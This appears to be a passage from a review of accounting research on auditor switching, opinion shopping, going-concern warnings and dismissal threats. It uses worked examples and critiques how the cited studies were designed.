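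Shopping switchers also restated the accounts from their first year with the new auditor more often than other switchers. The difference between shopping switchers and companies that kept their auditor was smaller. If 10% of the companies that kept their auditor restated, the paper's estimates would imply about 12% for shopping switchers and 8% for other switchers. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the difference between 12% and 10% falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

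New auditors charged companies that switched auditors to shop for opinions about 6% more than other new clients in the full sample, and about 13% more when the comparison covered only companies that switched. The authors expected higher fees if auditors were compromising their independence. They considered whether the auditors were charging for extra work on risky clients, but rejected this explanation because extra work should have improved audit quality. That argument depends on how well they measured quality. When they compared shoppers with similar companies, the estimated fee differences were larger, at 0.11 and 0.16 on a logarithmic scale, but the difference was insignificant in one test and significant only at the 10% level in another, because the matched samples were smaller and the estimates less precise.

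### Switching after a going-concern opinion

Desai and colleagues studied 3,795 company-years from 2004 to 2015 in which US companies had both a loss and negative working capital (short-term debts greater than short-term assets). They wanted to test for shopping after a going-concern opinion, but only a quarter of these company-years followed one. Companies changed auditor in 8.3% of cases.

Warnings were less persistent when companies changed auditor, and companies predicted to gain more from changing were more likely to do so. The study's preferred explanation is leniency rather than recovery, because changing auditor does not improve a company's finances. That is true, but some companies may have begun to recover before they switched.

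The link between predicted gain and switching shows only that companies switched more often after a warning, as Chow and Rice had found in 1982. The predicted gain combines last year's opinion with variables already in the switching equation. When the researchers replaced the predicted gain with last year's opinion, the result was equally strong, with a z-statistic of 8.45 in both versions.

The study concludes that shopping was more common in moves to smaller firms than in moves to the Big Four. The coefficient on the predicted gain was −1.25 among companies with a non-Big Four auditor that year and −0.75 among those with a Big Four auditor. The study describes the Big Four result as significant at the 5% level but prints a z-statistic of −0.22, which would be far from significant, so one of the two is presumably an error. The study reports no test of whether the two coefficients differ.

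If the difference is real, it could be because smaller firms are more lenient or because the Big Four turn away companies with warnings. The study did not follow the companies afterward to see whether their clean opinions were justified.

### From worse outcomes to impaired independence

Choi's team concludes from its two studies that new auditors gave in to clients who had shopped for them. Their argument has three premises:

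1. Companies that switched auditors to shop had worse outcomes than other companies.
2. Weaker audits caused the difference, rather than the companies' own condition.
3. The audits were weaker because the auditors gave in to pressure.

Fairly good evidence links opinion shopping to worse outcomes, particularly when the comparison is with other companies that switched auditor. But troubled companies may both change auditor and publish unreliable accounts, whoever signs the audit report.

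Companies in the working paper's shopping group look more troubled than the other switchers. Before the switch, 46% of the shopping group had a going-concern warning, compared with 6% of the others. Afterward, the figures were 47% and 13%. Many companies in the shopping group were therefore weak enough for the new auditor to issue a warning too.

Accounts from before a switch also tend to be unreliable. Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013) found that accounts from the final years of an audit relationship were later restated more often, which they attribute to departing auditors putting in less effort. But companies about to change auditors may have had worse accounts to begin with. The abstract of the later version by Aier, Jones and colleagues omits the restatement result, so that result deserves less weight. The abstract does report that outgoing auditors issued more going-concern opinions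 in their last year. If auditors become stricter just before they leave, their successors may look lenient while applying an ordinary standard.

Choi and colleagues have some evidence against the distress explanation. They controlled for size, debt, losses and cash flow, and the accruals result held when they looked only at loss-making companies or compared shoppers with similar companies. They also found higher audit quality at companies that received a warning and kept their auditor than at companies without a warning the year before. If distress alone explained poor accounts, those that kept their auditor after a warning should have looked worse. However, they may have differed in other ways, such as having managers more willing to accept bad news. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not fully solve this problem.

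Only the shoppers that switched auditors had worse outcomes. Impaired independence could explain this, but so could financial distress, because the method counts many stable companies as shoppers just for keeping their auditor. A better test would compare switchers with companies in equally bad condition that kept their auditor even though they were predicted to gain a similar amount from leaving.

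If weaker audits did cause the worse outcomes, the reason could be that new auditors were unfamiliar with their clients. But companies that switched for other reasons had equally new auditors, and in the working paper they had fewer restatements than companies that kept their auditor. Unfamiliarity could still explain the results if troubled companies are harder for a new auditor to understand.

Chung and colleagues argue that new auditors are easier to pressure because they have spent money learning about a client and need to keep it for several years to recover the cost. An early dismissal could also damage their reputation. The client has paid to search for a new auditor, which suggests it badly wants a better opinion. Their explanation is plausible, although Lu's theoretical model predicts that the new auditor will do a better audit than the old one.

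Some shoppers may instead have chosen audit firms that did poor work for everyone. Firms and offices that took on more companies switching auditors to shop for opinions also had lower audit quality for their other clients. These auditors tended to be outside the Big Four, with less reputation to lose and less money to pay damages. This is evidence of weak auditing, but not necessarily of giving in to a particular client. Which firm or office a company moves to may matter more than the switch itself, since Chen and colleagues found that companies that successfully shopped between offices of one firm had better later earnings quality than unsuccessful shoppers.

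Choi advises ordinary investors to be more cautious about any company that changes auditor after a going-concern opinion. This advice is sensible whether the new auditor is weak or the company is simply in trouble. Regulators need to know which explanation is right, because restricting auditor changes would do little for investors if the accounts would have been just as unreliable under the old auditor.

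## Auditor conservatism and accounting disputes before a change

A company that changes auditors may be leaving an unusually strict one. Many of the disputes behind these changes are about how much profit the company can report, and never appear in the audit opinion.

### How auditors and managers bargain over profit

Negotiation is part of most audits because accounting standards can be unclear and many figures depend on judgement, as van Elten (2018) explains in *Essays on Experimental Audit Research*. Antle and Nalebuff (1991) modelled this bargaining mathematically in *Conservatism and Auditor-Client Negotiations*. They concluded that auditors are not conservative and never issue a conservative report, according to *An Extension of Anile and Nallebuff's Conservatism and Auditor‐Client Negotiations* (2002). An auditor can still open with a cautious demand and then sign accounts that are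 not cautious.

An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how. A company has lost $2 million, $4 million or $6 million on unsold stock, each equally likely. The manager knows which, but the auditor does not. The auditor proposes a write-down, which reduces profit by the same amount. The manager accepts it if it is no larger than the true loss. Otherwise the manager objects, and the auditor has to spend $300,000 on extra work, which reveals the true figure. Each $1 million of error in the final accounts, whether profit is too high or too low, costs the auditor an average of $100,000 in legal claims and lost reputation.

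| Proposed write-down | True loss $2m | True loss $4m | True loss $6m | Average cost to auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | Accepted, correct | Accepted, profit $2m too high | Accepted, profit $4m too high | $200,000 |
| $4m | Disputed, corrected to $2m | Accepted, correct | Accepted, profit $2m too high | $167,000 |
| $6m | Disputed, corrected to $2m | Disputed, corrected to $4m | Accepted, correct | $200,000 |

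The auditor does best by proposing a loss of $4 million. If the true loss is $2 million, the manager has to argue the auditor down from twice the right amount. Yet the final accounts never understate profit, and they overstate it when the true loss is $6 million, because the manager corrects only errors that would make profit look too low.

This conclusion assumes that errors in either direction cost the auditor the same. In the 2002 extension, overstated profit costs the auditor more, and auditors can then be conservative and issue conservative reports. In the example, suppose each $1 million of overstated profit costs the auditor $300,000. The average costs of the three proposals become $600,000, $300,000 and $200,000, so the auditor now opens at $6 million. The final accounts can also be too cautious if the extra work doesn't establish the size of the loss. Suppose the loss is still equally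 likely to be $1 million or $3 million. Insisting on $3 million costs the auditor $100,000 on average, while allowing $1 million costs $300,000. The auditor therefore insists on $3 million, and half the time the company reports $2 million too little profit.

Unequal costs are the more realistic assumption, because investors sue auditors almost exclusively over overstated earnings, according to research cited in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* In *The Effect of Audit Quality on Earnings Management*, Becker, Defond and colleagues (1998) cite earlier work as suggesting that auditors object more to choices that raise earnings than to those that lower them. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2016) found that auditors adjusted clients' figures downward more often than upward. The auditors weren't necessarily over-cautious, since some adjustments may only have removed profit that managers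 should not have claimed.

### Were switching companies judged more strictly?

In a 1994 study, Krishnan tested for strictness in audit opinions by comparing the thresholds auditors applied to companies that later switched auditors with those they applied to other companies. Researchers can't observe a threshold directly, so they have to infer it from many opinions. The method scores each company's financial distress from its accounts, then finds the cutoff that best fits the opinions in each group.

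Suppose that at a certain level of distress, 16% of companies that keep their auditor receive a modified opinion, compared with 31% of those about to switch. These rates correspond to probit scores of −1 and −0.5, so the switching companies' auditors appear to use a threshold for modifying opinions that is 0.5 lower.

Older research found that companies leave their auditors after bad opinions. Krishnan found that auditors had also judged the switching companies more strictly than other companies. A company may be more likely to leave over a warning that it thinks most auditors would not have given than over one that any auditor would give.

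However, the method counts any bad opinion that the accounts can't explain as strictness, though the auditor may just have been well informed. If an auditor issued a warning because it knew that a bank was about to call in a loan, the warning would look harsh to a researcher who had only the published ratios. A successor who learned about the loan would probably issue a warning too, which would fit Krishnan's other result, that companies did not get better opinions after switching.

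### Profits in the last year and the first

DeFond and Subramanyam (1998), in *Auditor changes and discretionary accruals*, looked for signs of auditor conservatism in companies' reported profits. Discretionary accruals reduced income in the outgoing auditor's last year but were generally insignificant in the successor's first year. The reductions were concentrated among companies with a higher expected risk of litigation.

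DeFond and Subramanyam suggest that fear of lawsuits makes auditors prefer cautious accounting, and that managers dismiss them in the hope of finding someone more reasonable. They accept that financial distress could also explain the results. Another possibility is that the managers wanted to inflate profits and the old auditor would not let them. These explanations imply different outcomes after the switch.

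| Why the company left | Profits under the new auditor | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| The old auditor was over-cautious | Accruals return to normal, or raise profit for a while as excess provisions unwind | No unusual number of restatements |
| The manager wanted to inflate profits | Accruals raise profit | More downward restatements and poor share returns |
| The company's risk had risen | Accruals stay low if the trouble continues, or return to normal if the company took its losses at once | More warnings and failures, whoever the auditor is |

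The insignificant accruals in the first year count against the idea that most of these companies went on to inflate their profits. A few could still have done so, because an average near zero can hide large differences between companies.

It is harder to tell whether the old auditor was too cautious or the risk was real. Suppose the old auditor insisted on setting aside $5 million for customers' unpaid bills when $3 million would have been enough. Once customers have paid, the company can release the extra $2 million, which raises a later year's profit. If over-caution was common and companies released the excess quickly, accruals should have been positive in the new auditor's first year. Genuine losses do not reverse this way, so the absence of a rebound supports the distress explanation, but only weakly, because some provisions take years to reverse and a new auditor may be reluctant to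 allow their release in its first audit.

The litigation result also leaves the question open. Investors are more likely to sue when a company is in trouble, so auditors who feared lawsuits and auditors who saw real losses would have pushed reported profits down at many of the same companies. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* found more going-concern opinions after switches during year-end audit work. This is more direct evidence of real risk, since a company switching to escape an over-cautious auditor would not expect more of these opinions.

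If the old auditor really was over-cautious, switching could make the accounts more accurate. Ye (2023), in *The Theory of Auditing Economics*, cites theoretical work showing that opinion shopping does not necessarily lead to untruthful reporting, but adds that research on negotiations between managers and auditors is still limited.

### Changes in estimates after a switch

*Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* offers the best evidence that some managers switch auditors to inflate profits. It covers 1,809 auditor changes at 1,528 US companies between 2004 and 2015, and compares the three years before each change with the three years after. It counts changes in individual accounting estimates instead of measuring total accruals. For example, a company that spreads the cost of a $10 million machine over ten years instead of five cuts its annual depreciation from $2 million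 to $1 million, which adds $1 million to profit without any change in cash. US companies must disclose the effect of a change in estimate, so researchers don't need a statistical model to calculate it.

The researchers read the filings and separated changes that management controlled from those involving an outsider, such as a court, a tax authority or an independent appraiser.

| Change in estimate | Before the switch | After the switch |
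|---|---|---|
| Discretionary, raising profit | 82 | 180 |
| Discretionary, lowering profit | 88 | 76 |
| Involving an outsider | 69 | 91 |

Only the discretionary increases rose significantly in number, and their average size doubled from 1.1% to 2.2% of total assets. Changes to the lives or salvage values of long-term assets rose from 25 to 50, and changes to revenue recognition from 1 to 25.

Companies that raised their reported profits after switching auditors became about 6 percentage points more likely to restate them downward, in a sample where the average rate was 4.8%. Their share returns were also 26% lower than those of companies that made such changes before a switch. An over-cautious former auditor could explain some of the increases, because a more relaxed successor would allow reasonable ones that it had blocked. But reasonable increases should not lead to later restatements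 or lower returns. Among distressed companies, the increases went with a drop of about 15 percentage points in the chance of a going-concern opinion, so a dispute over profit can also affect the opinion.

Swisher Hygiene, a company in the study's sample, extended the estimated lives of its fixed assets in 2011, which cut its depreciation by $1.6 million. In 2016 the SEC charged it with fraudulent accounting in six other areas during 2011. The case fits well with the study's view that a convenient change in estimates is a visible sign of wider manipulation, but one case isn't enough to establish how often that is true.

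There were 180 increases after the switch, about 90 more than if the earlier rate had continued. The extra increases amount to only one for every 20 auditor changes, and some companies made more than one. A group this small would barely change an average, which helps reconcile the study with DeFond and Subramanyam's average near zero. The number of extra increases is not an upper limit on inflated profits, because managers have many other ways to raise profits.

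The discretionary reductions provide a rough test of whether auditors were too cautious. If companies were leaving auditors who forced low estimates on them, these reductions should have become much rarer after the switch. They fell only from 88 to 76, which the researchers treated as no change. The researchers could not tell whether the new auditors knowingly accepted the inflated estimates or didn't know the client well enough to challenge them.

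### Companies that disclosed a disagreement

US companies have to disclose some disagreements with their auditors, so researchers can study cases where conflict definitely occurred. PwC resigned as SonicWall's auditor in 2005 after one such dispute, over how much to set aside for goods that customers would return. A smaller reserve would have increased SonicWall's profit.

Dhaliwal, Schatzberg and Trombley (1993) found that companies reporting a disagreement tended to have poor earnings and share price performance, more debt and lower current assets. DeFond and Jiambalvo (1993) found that disagreements were more likely when loan agreements or pay arrangements gave managers a reason to raise profits.

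The first result seems to favour real risk as the explanation and the second inflated profit, but the same company can have both. Suppose a loan agreement requires a profit of at least $10 million, and the auditor wants a write-down that would reduce profit to $9.5 million. The company is in greater danger than before, its manager has more reason to resist, and the auditor may be more worried about a lawsuit. Disclosed disagreements therefore show what managers and auditors fight about, but not who was right.

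They probably also leave out many disputes. Lennox cites a 1982 study by Smith and Nichols, which found that share prices fell when companies disclosed a disagreement with their auditor. That gives both managers and shareholders a reason to prefer a quiet settlement.

Revised earnings announcements avoid some of this problem. Many companies publish their profits before the audit is complete, so if the audit changes the figure, both the profit the manager wanted and the audited profit are public. Haislip, Myers and others found in 2017 that companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor if they had to revise the announced figure, especially when the revision made them miss an important target. Managers evidently dislike being corrected, but a justified correction is as likely to annoy them as an over-cautious one.

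### Aggressive accounting and clean opinions

Chou, Lin and Lin (2025), in *The impacts of aggressive accounting choices on auditor changes*, adapted Lennox's framework to US companies from 2002 to 2018. They found that companies with aggressive accounting were more likely to switch auditors when they received favourable opinions. These companies tended to dismiss their auditors rather than have them resign, and to choose smaller audit firms as successors. Lennox's final American model would have classed these dismissals as ordinary because they followed clean opinions.

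The companies often kept their accounting practices after changing auditors, which suggests that they wanted to protect those practices, perhaps because the old auditor had begun to object. But the old auditor may have had no objection. Financial trouble could explain both the accounting and the change, since struggling companies are more tempted to make their profits look better and also have reason to look for a smaller, cheaper audit firm. Evidence that the old auditor had proposed adjustments shortly before its dismissal would help decide between these explanations, but audit firms do not normally publish it.

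The choice of new auditor appears to affect how cautiously a company reports after a switch. *Auditor's Downward Switch, Governance, and Accounting Conservatism* finds that companies leaving the largest audit firms reported less cautiously in the year after the switch. The decline was mainly among companies that moved to small firms, and did not appear among those that moved to the second tier, BDO or Grant Thornton. If the old auditors' excessive caution fully explained the decline, companies that moved to the second tier should have become less cautious too.

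### Goodwill write-downs

Goodwill is the part of an acquisition price that exceeds the value of the assets the buyer can identify separately. It stays on the balance sheet until the acquired business is worth less than its recorded value, and then the company must write it down. Judging whether that has happened depends on management's forecasts of future cash flows, which the auditor has to assess.

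Small differences in the assumptions can have large effects. Suppose an acquired business has a recorded value of $100 million and should bring in $10 million a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, it is worth $10 million ÷ 0.10 = $100 million, so no write-down is necessary. At 11%, it is worth about $91 million, and the company has to report a loss of about $9 million. The manager and the auditor could each defend their rate in good faith.

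Ayres, Neal, Reid and Shipman (2019) studied how goodwill write-downs relate to auditor dismissals. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* cites their work in explaining that a client may want to leave an auditor who proposes an estimate that lowers profit. But it argues that auditors probably do not often start such disputes, citing a 2015 study by Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous, who found that auditors of complex estimates overwhelmingly check management's model and seldom build their own. A dismissal over goodwill is therefore more likely to follow an auditor's challenge to an optimistic forecast than a write-down the auditor was the first to propose.

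A failing acquisition can cause both a goodwill write-down and a search for a cheaper audit, so a dismissal after a write-down does not by itself show that the client was punishing its auditor. A fairer test would compare companies whose acquisitions had deteriorated equally but whose auditors had reached different conclusions. Later cash flows would also help show whether the old auditor was right. If the business regularly earned more than the old auditor had expected, the write-down was probably too cautious. If the new auditor accepted the remaining goodwill and the company had to write it off two years later, the old auditor probably had good reason to object.

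## Going-concern opinions and the threat of dismissal

An auditor who fears dismissal may drop a going-concern warning and keep the client, so researchers have no switch to study. Suppose an auditor tells a finance director in February that a warning is likely, and the director mentions that the board is considering inviting other firms to bid for next year's audit. The auditor reconsiders the company's refinancing plan, decides it will probably succeed, and signs a clean opinion in March. The board then drops the idea of inviting bids, and the public record shows a clean opinion from the same auditor as the year before.

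Nobody in this example made an explicit threat, and the auditor may believe the second look was justified. Choi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fear of dismissal alone may influence an incumbent's opinion.

Lennox's test could miss this kind of pressure. If every incumbent gave in until it was as lenient as its likely replacement, no company would gain by switching. The test would then find no shopping, even if auditors had issued many clean opinions under pressure.

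### What an auditor loses with a client

An incumbent auditor usually loses future profits when a client leaves, as DeAngelo explained in 1981. Simunic and Stein (1986) set out the argument in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*. A first audit costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the client's business and records work. Any rival would have to pay for the same learning, so the incumbent can charge more than its own costs in later years. Firms bidding for a new client expect those profits and compete for them by cutting the first-year fee, a practice known as low-balling.

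Suppose the first audit costs $150,000 and each later one costs $100,000. The auditor expects to keep the client for five years and to charge $120,000 a year after the first. The four later years should bring in a profit of $80,000, so competition pushes the first fee down to $70,000, which is $80,000 below cost. Ignoring interest, the auditor breaks even over the five years. When it decides on its second-year opinion, it still expects a profit of $60,000 from the remaining three years. This expected profit is its quasi-rent, which it loses if the client leaves.

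DeAngelo argued that low first-year fees do not themselves impair independence. The auditor has already lost the $80,000, whatever it decides now, so only the future profit gives the client power over the auditor. Banning low first-year fees would leave that profit in place.

Simunic and Stein call the argument mechanistic and point out that nobody had yet shown that auditing has a significant learning curve. Without one, a rival could do the work as cheaply as the incumbent, so the incumbent could not charge more than its costs. A client might still have power over its auditor for other reasons, for example if it also bought tax advice that was profitable for the auditor.

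### When giving in pays

An auditor who believes a warning is justified can compare the cost of issuing it with the cost of leaving it out. In a simplified form of DeAngelo's argument, an auditor who cares only about money drops the warning if:

a × Q > b × (L + R)

Here a is the amount by which a warning raises the chance of dismissal, and Q is the quasi-rent from this client. On the other side, b is the chance that failing to warn later gets the auditor into trouble, usually because the client fails. L is the resulting legal cost, and R is the profit the auditor would lose from other clients because of the damage to its reputation.

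The table compares two hypothetical audit firms facing the same client. A going-concern warning raises the chance of dismissal by 25 percentage points, and omitting it carries a 5% chance of exposure. If exposed, either firm would pay $100,000 in legal costs and lose a fifth of its quasi-rents from other clients, which are worth $60,000 per client.

| | Small firm, 10 clients | Large firm, 1,000 clients |
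|---|---|---|
| Quasi-rent from this client (Q) | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Quasi-rents from all other clients | $540,000 | $59.9 million |
| Loss from other clients if exposed (R) | $108,000 | $12.0 million |
| Expected cost of issuing the warning | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Expected cost of dropping it | $10,400 | $604,000 |

DeAngelo described an auditor's profits from its other clients as a "collateral bond", because the auditor forfeits them if it cheats. A firm with more clients has more to lose, so the argument predicts that larger firms will be more independent and will issue a going-concern warning that a small firm would drop to keep the client.

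That prediction depends heavily on the assumption that both firms would lose the same share of their other clients. One bad audit might ruin a local firm but hardly affect a national one. In the example, either firm has reason to issue the warning only if it would lose at least four other clients if exposed. A large firm that expected to lose three of its 1,000 clients would give in, as the small one does.

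Legal liability can make up for a small firm's lack of a bond. If the legal cost of exposure rose from $100,000 to $200,000, the small firm's expected cost of dropping the warning would rise to $15,400, just enough to make it issue the warning.

A partner's interests may also differ from the firm's. A partner whose pay depends on ten local clients may behave more like the small firm, unless someone at head office reviews the decision. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) therefore examines how individual offices treat their large clients. Among potentially distressed companies, larger clients were more likely to receive going-concern warnings, and in a broader sample they had smaller accruals. The study attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations. A large client pays more, but its failure attracts more publicity and bigger lawsuits, so both sides of the inequality grow with the client's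 size.

### When a client would carry out the threat

Dismissing an auditor cannot undo a warning the auditor has already published. The client gains from switching only if the next auditor is likely to give a better opinion, and if that opinion is worth more than the cost of finding a new firm and the suspicion a dismissal may arouse. An auditor who knows the client would gain little by leaving can ignore the threat of dismissal.

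Magee and Tseng (1990) modelled audit fees and independence and concluded that quasi-rents endanger independence only in limited circumstances, notably when auditors disagree about the right accounting treatment. If every audit firm would issue the same warning, a company gains nothing by switching auditors. This protection is weakest for going-concern opinions, because auditors can reasonably disagree about what counts as substantial doubt.

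Dye (1991) found that an auditor's quasi-rent disappears if investors can see it. Investors who know that a company pays its auditor well above cost will suspect that the auditor has something to lose and trust its opinion less, so the company has no reason to pay the extra. This requires investors to know roughly what the audit costs. US companies have disclosed their audit fees since 2001, but not the hours worked, so investors cannot easily tell a generous fee from the price of a difficult audit.

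Teoh (1992), in *Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches*, modelled how investors interpret an auditor's dismissal. In one version of the model, auditors follow a fixed rule, and in the other, a bad opinion can lead to dismissal. The share price reaction depends on the opinion the company received before the switch. It can be negative even if switching is free and the auditor and company never collude, but a switch can also be good for investors.

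An invented example, much simpler than Teoh's model, shows how both can happen:

- **After a clean opinion:** Of 1,000 companies, 100 privately expect a warning next year. Thirty of them dismiss their auditor, as do 45 of the other 900 for ordinary reasons. Investors who see a dismissal should raise their estimate of the chance that a warning was coming from 10% to 40% (30 of 75).
- **After a warning:** Of 100 companies, 40 are sound but have an unusually strict auditor. Twenty of those 40 leave, along with 12 of the 60 companies in real trouble. A switch then raises the chance that the company is sound from 40% to 63% (20 of 32).

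The more companies change auditor for ordinary reasons, the less investors can learn from a dismissal. If 11% of the 900 companies with nothing to hide changed auditor, the 40% in the first case would fall to 23%. Investors also have to be attentive, and Amin, Eshleman and Guo found that investors punished opinion shopping less when they were optimistic.

Early evidence of a market penalty was weak. Simunic and Stein describe a 1983 study by Nichols and Smith of 51 listed companies that switched between Big Eight and smaller auditors. Share prices tended to fall after moves to smaller auditors and rise after moves to the Big Eight, but the average differences were not statistically significant. With so small a sample, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

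Lu (2006), in *Does Opinion Shopping Impair Auditor Independence and Audit Quality?*, modeled the threat of dismissal, the switch and other people's reactions together. Lu concluded that neither the old nor the new auditor compromises its independence, and that the new auditor does a better audit. But switching reduces potential understatements in the accounts and increases potential overstatements.

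These results can all hold because a company can benefit from a second auditor even if both auditors are honest. Suppose each auditor misses a real overstatement of profit 20% of the time, and the company dismisses any auditor who finds it. The chance that the overstatement survives rises from 20% to 36% (20% + 80% × 20%). If the new auditor is suspicious and checks harder, missing the overstatement only 10% of the time, the chance is 28%. A second auditor also protects a company whose figures were right. If each auditor wrongly demands lower profits 20% of the time, both will do so only 4% of the time.

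In Lu's model, companies gain less from opinion shopping because of how investors and the new auditor react. This effect depends on both noticing the switch and treating it as a possible bad sign. An audit firm that sees a new client mainly as a source of fees may not check harder. Choi's team found weaker audits after shopping switches, which does not fit Lu's prediction, though the team may have misidentified which companies were shopping.

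Investors can react only when a company dismisses its auditor, so they don't punish a company whose threat of dismissal succeeds. At most, they can make companies less willing to carry out such threats.

### Whether warnings cost auditors their clients

Auditors who issue going-concern opinions lose clients. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (1998) found that US companies changed auditors more often after receiving one. Carey, Geiger and O'Connell (2008) found that Australian companies that had received their first going-concern opinion were more likely to switch auditors than similar distressed companies that had not. The auditors who issued these opinions also lost proportionately more fees, because some of the clients left and others failed.

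These studies are good evidence that issuing a warning can lose an auditor the client, but they do not show that the threat of dismissal changed any auditor's opinion. Every auditor who lost a client in them had issued the warning anyway. Auditors who withheld a warning to keep a client would be in the comparison groups, among those who gave distressed companies clean opinions, and cannot be distinguished from auditors who saw no need for a warning.

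Belgian companies have to engage an audit firm for three years at a time, so a threat to leave is more credible in the third year than in the first two. Vanstraelen (2003), in *Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect*, found that companies were four times more likely to switch at the end of the term if they received a going-concern opinion in the final year than if they received one in either of the previous two.

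A company that received a warning in the first year and was still in business at the end of the third has had time to recover or to settle its differences with the auditor. It may have less reason to leave than a company warned more recently, even if it was just as angry at the time. The result therefore may not mean that companies punish a recent warning, though that is the obvious explanation. It also measures only what clients did after a warning, while a threat of dismissal has to affect the auditor before the warning is issued.

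Blay and Geiger (2013) found that auditors were less likely to issue going-concern opinions to US clients that later paid them more. Future fees measure a quasi-rent better than current fees because they are what the auditor would lose if dismissed. However, the opinion may have affected the fees. A company with a clean opinion finds it easier to raise money and expand, and then needs a bigger audit, while a company with a going-concern opinion may have to cut its spending.

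*The Effect of Dismissal Threat on Auditor Independence* (2005) tries to measure the threat directly. It uses a model of auditor switches to predict how likely each distressed company would have been to leave its auditor if it had received the opposite opinion. It distinguishes companies that wanted a clean opinion from those that wanted a "shared" one, which involves other auditors.

Going-concern opinions became less common as the predicted threat of dismissal over a shared opinion rose, but more common as the predicted threat over a clean opinion rose. The researchers think auditors resisted the demand for a clean opinion because giving in would have led to greater losses from lawsuits and damaged reputations. This fits the inequality, since an auditor who gives a shared opinion may expect to bear less of the blame.

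The rise in warnings under a stronger threat is still odd, because auditors' resistance would explain only why the number did not fall. The rise may reflect financial distress, since companies close to failure are likely both to receive a warning and to leave their auditor over it. If this bias affects both results in the same way, the drop in warnings under the threat of dismissal over a shared opinion is the more convincing finding, because it appeared despite the bias.

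### Whether a warning hastens failure

A going-concern warning can help cause the failure it warns of, an effect researchers call the self-fulfilling prophecy. A bank may refuse to renew a loan, suppliers may demand cash in advance, and customers may avoid a company that might not survive to honour its guarantees.

A going-concern warning can make failure more likely, which gives even honest companies a reason to resist one. Suppose a company will be worth $20 million to its shareholders if it survives and nothing if it fails. It has a 20% chance of failing, and a warning would raise that to 25%. The warning costs the shareholders $1 million on average, more than eight times the $120,000 audit fee in the earlier example. A manager who is truthful about the company's position would still be willing to fight hard, threaten to change auditors or pay for another opinion. Resistance is therefore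 poor evidence that a company is hiding something. A company that is almost certain to fail may have less reason to resist, because a warning can hardly worsen its chances, although a delay may still suit managers who want to keep their jobs.

The auditor also has a reason to hesitate, because it loses the client if the client fails. An extra five-percentage-point chance of failure raises the expected cost of issuing the warning in the earlier example from $15,000 to about $18,000, even if the client makes no threat.

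*Strategic Auditor Behavior and Going-Concern Decisions* (Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker, 1997) models a game between a client and its auditor that includes both the self-fulfilling prophecy and the threat of dismissal. A stronger self-fulfilling effect makes the auditor less willing to issue a warning and the client more willing to switch auditors to avoid one. A more credible threat of dismissal also discourages warnings. The client is also more willing to switch when auditors are more likely to disagree, the condition that Magee and Tseng emphasised.

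Auditors in the model also tend to issue fewer warnings when they are worse at predicting which clients will survive, so a shortage of warnings can come from honest uncertainty as well as from pressure. For example, suppose 20 of 100 clients will fail, and an auditor's forecasts are right 90% of the time. The auditor will predict failure for 26 clients, 18 of which (69%) will fail. If the forecasts are right only 70% of the time, the auditor will predict failure for 38 clients, 14 of which (37%) will fail. An auditor who issues a warning only when failure is more likely than not would therefore issue 26 warnings in the first case and none in the second.

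The evidence that going-concern opinions are self-fulfilling is mixed. Vanstraelen found that they significantly increased the probability of bankruptcy in Belgium. This is somewhat surprising because Belgian companies rely mainly on debt, and a bank can often learn about a borrower's troubles without the audit report. Carey and colleagues found no such effect in Australia.

A study of this kind has to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of whatever led the auditor to issue it. Suppose 200 companies have similar accounts, but 100 have just lost a major customer. Forty of those 100 will fail, compared with ten of the others. If auditors know about the lost customers and warn only those companies, the warned companies will fail four times as often, even if no lender reads the reports. The Belgian result could partly reflect such private knowledge.

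In the American research from the 1990s, only about 10% of companies with a warning filed for bankruptcy within a year. Even if the warnings caused all of those bankruptcies, they raised the bankruptcy rate by no more than about 10 percentage points. A warning may do other damage, such as forcing a company to borrow on worse terms or sell a division cheaply.

If going-concern warnings cause some companies to fail, they make auditors look more accurate than they are. For example, if auditors warn 100 companies that would each have a 20% chance of failing without a warning, researchers would expect 80 Type I errors, which are warnings to companies that survive. If the warnings raise the chance of failure to 25%, five more companies will fail on average, and researchers will count only 75 errors.

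The damage a going-concern warning does to a company is not a good enough reason to withhold it. Without the warning, a supplier who would have asked for cash may ship goods on credit and never get paid. If the auditor stays silent to protect the company's shareholders, those who keep lending to it unknowingly bear more of the risk.

### Why the effect of threats is hard to measure

Audit firms don't publish their drafts, so researchers can't see the best evidence of a threat, which would be a draft going-concern warning that an auditor dropped after talking with the client. They have to estimate which companies were likely to switch auditors, then check whether those companies' auditors were more lenient.

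In *Using machine learning to predict auditor switches*, Hunt, Rosser and Rowe (2020) estimated how likely companies that kept their auditor had been to switch. The companies more likely to switch were also more likely to have misstatements, and had larger abnormal accruals. The researchers think auditors were sacrificing quality to keep clients who might otherwise leave. They find this especially worrying because investors get no public signal of it. They also suggest that investors, audit firms and regulators could use their method to identify such companies in advance.

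Machine learning may predict auditor switches better than older methods, but a company's likelihood of switching is a rough measure of the threat of dismissal. Many companies that seem likely to leave want a lower fee and have no disagreement with their auditor. Weak companies are also more likely both to change auditor and to publish unreliable accounts.

Studying only companies that kept their auditor can also make it look as if auditors gave in to threats when they did not. Suppose 100 companies are likely to switch, half with strict auditors and half with lenient ones. Thirty of the strict auditors lose their client, compared with five of the lenient ones. Of the 65 companies that keep their auditor, 45 (69%) have a lenient one. These 65 companies will have worse accounts than average because most of the strict auditors have gone, even though no auditor gave in to a threat. To rule this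 out, researchers would need to show that the same auditor became more lenient with the same client as the threat of dismissal grew.

Deng, Li and Zhou, in *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching*, offer an explanation for switching that doesn't depend on threats or opinion shopping. In their model, the incumbent knows how much a client costs to audit, but a rival bidder does not. Suppose the cost is either $100,000 or $200,000 and the rival bids $150,000. The incumbent undercuts the bid if the cost is low and lets the client go if the cost is high, so the rival wins only when the audit costs more than it bid. Economists call this the winner's curse. A sensible rival will bid more cautiously, but companies that are costly to audit remain more likely to switch.

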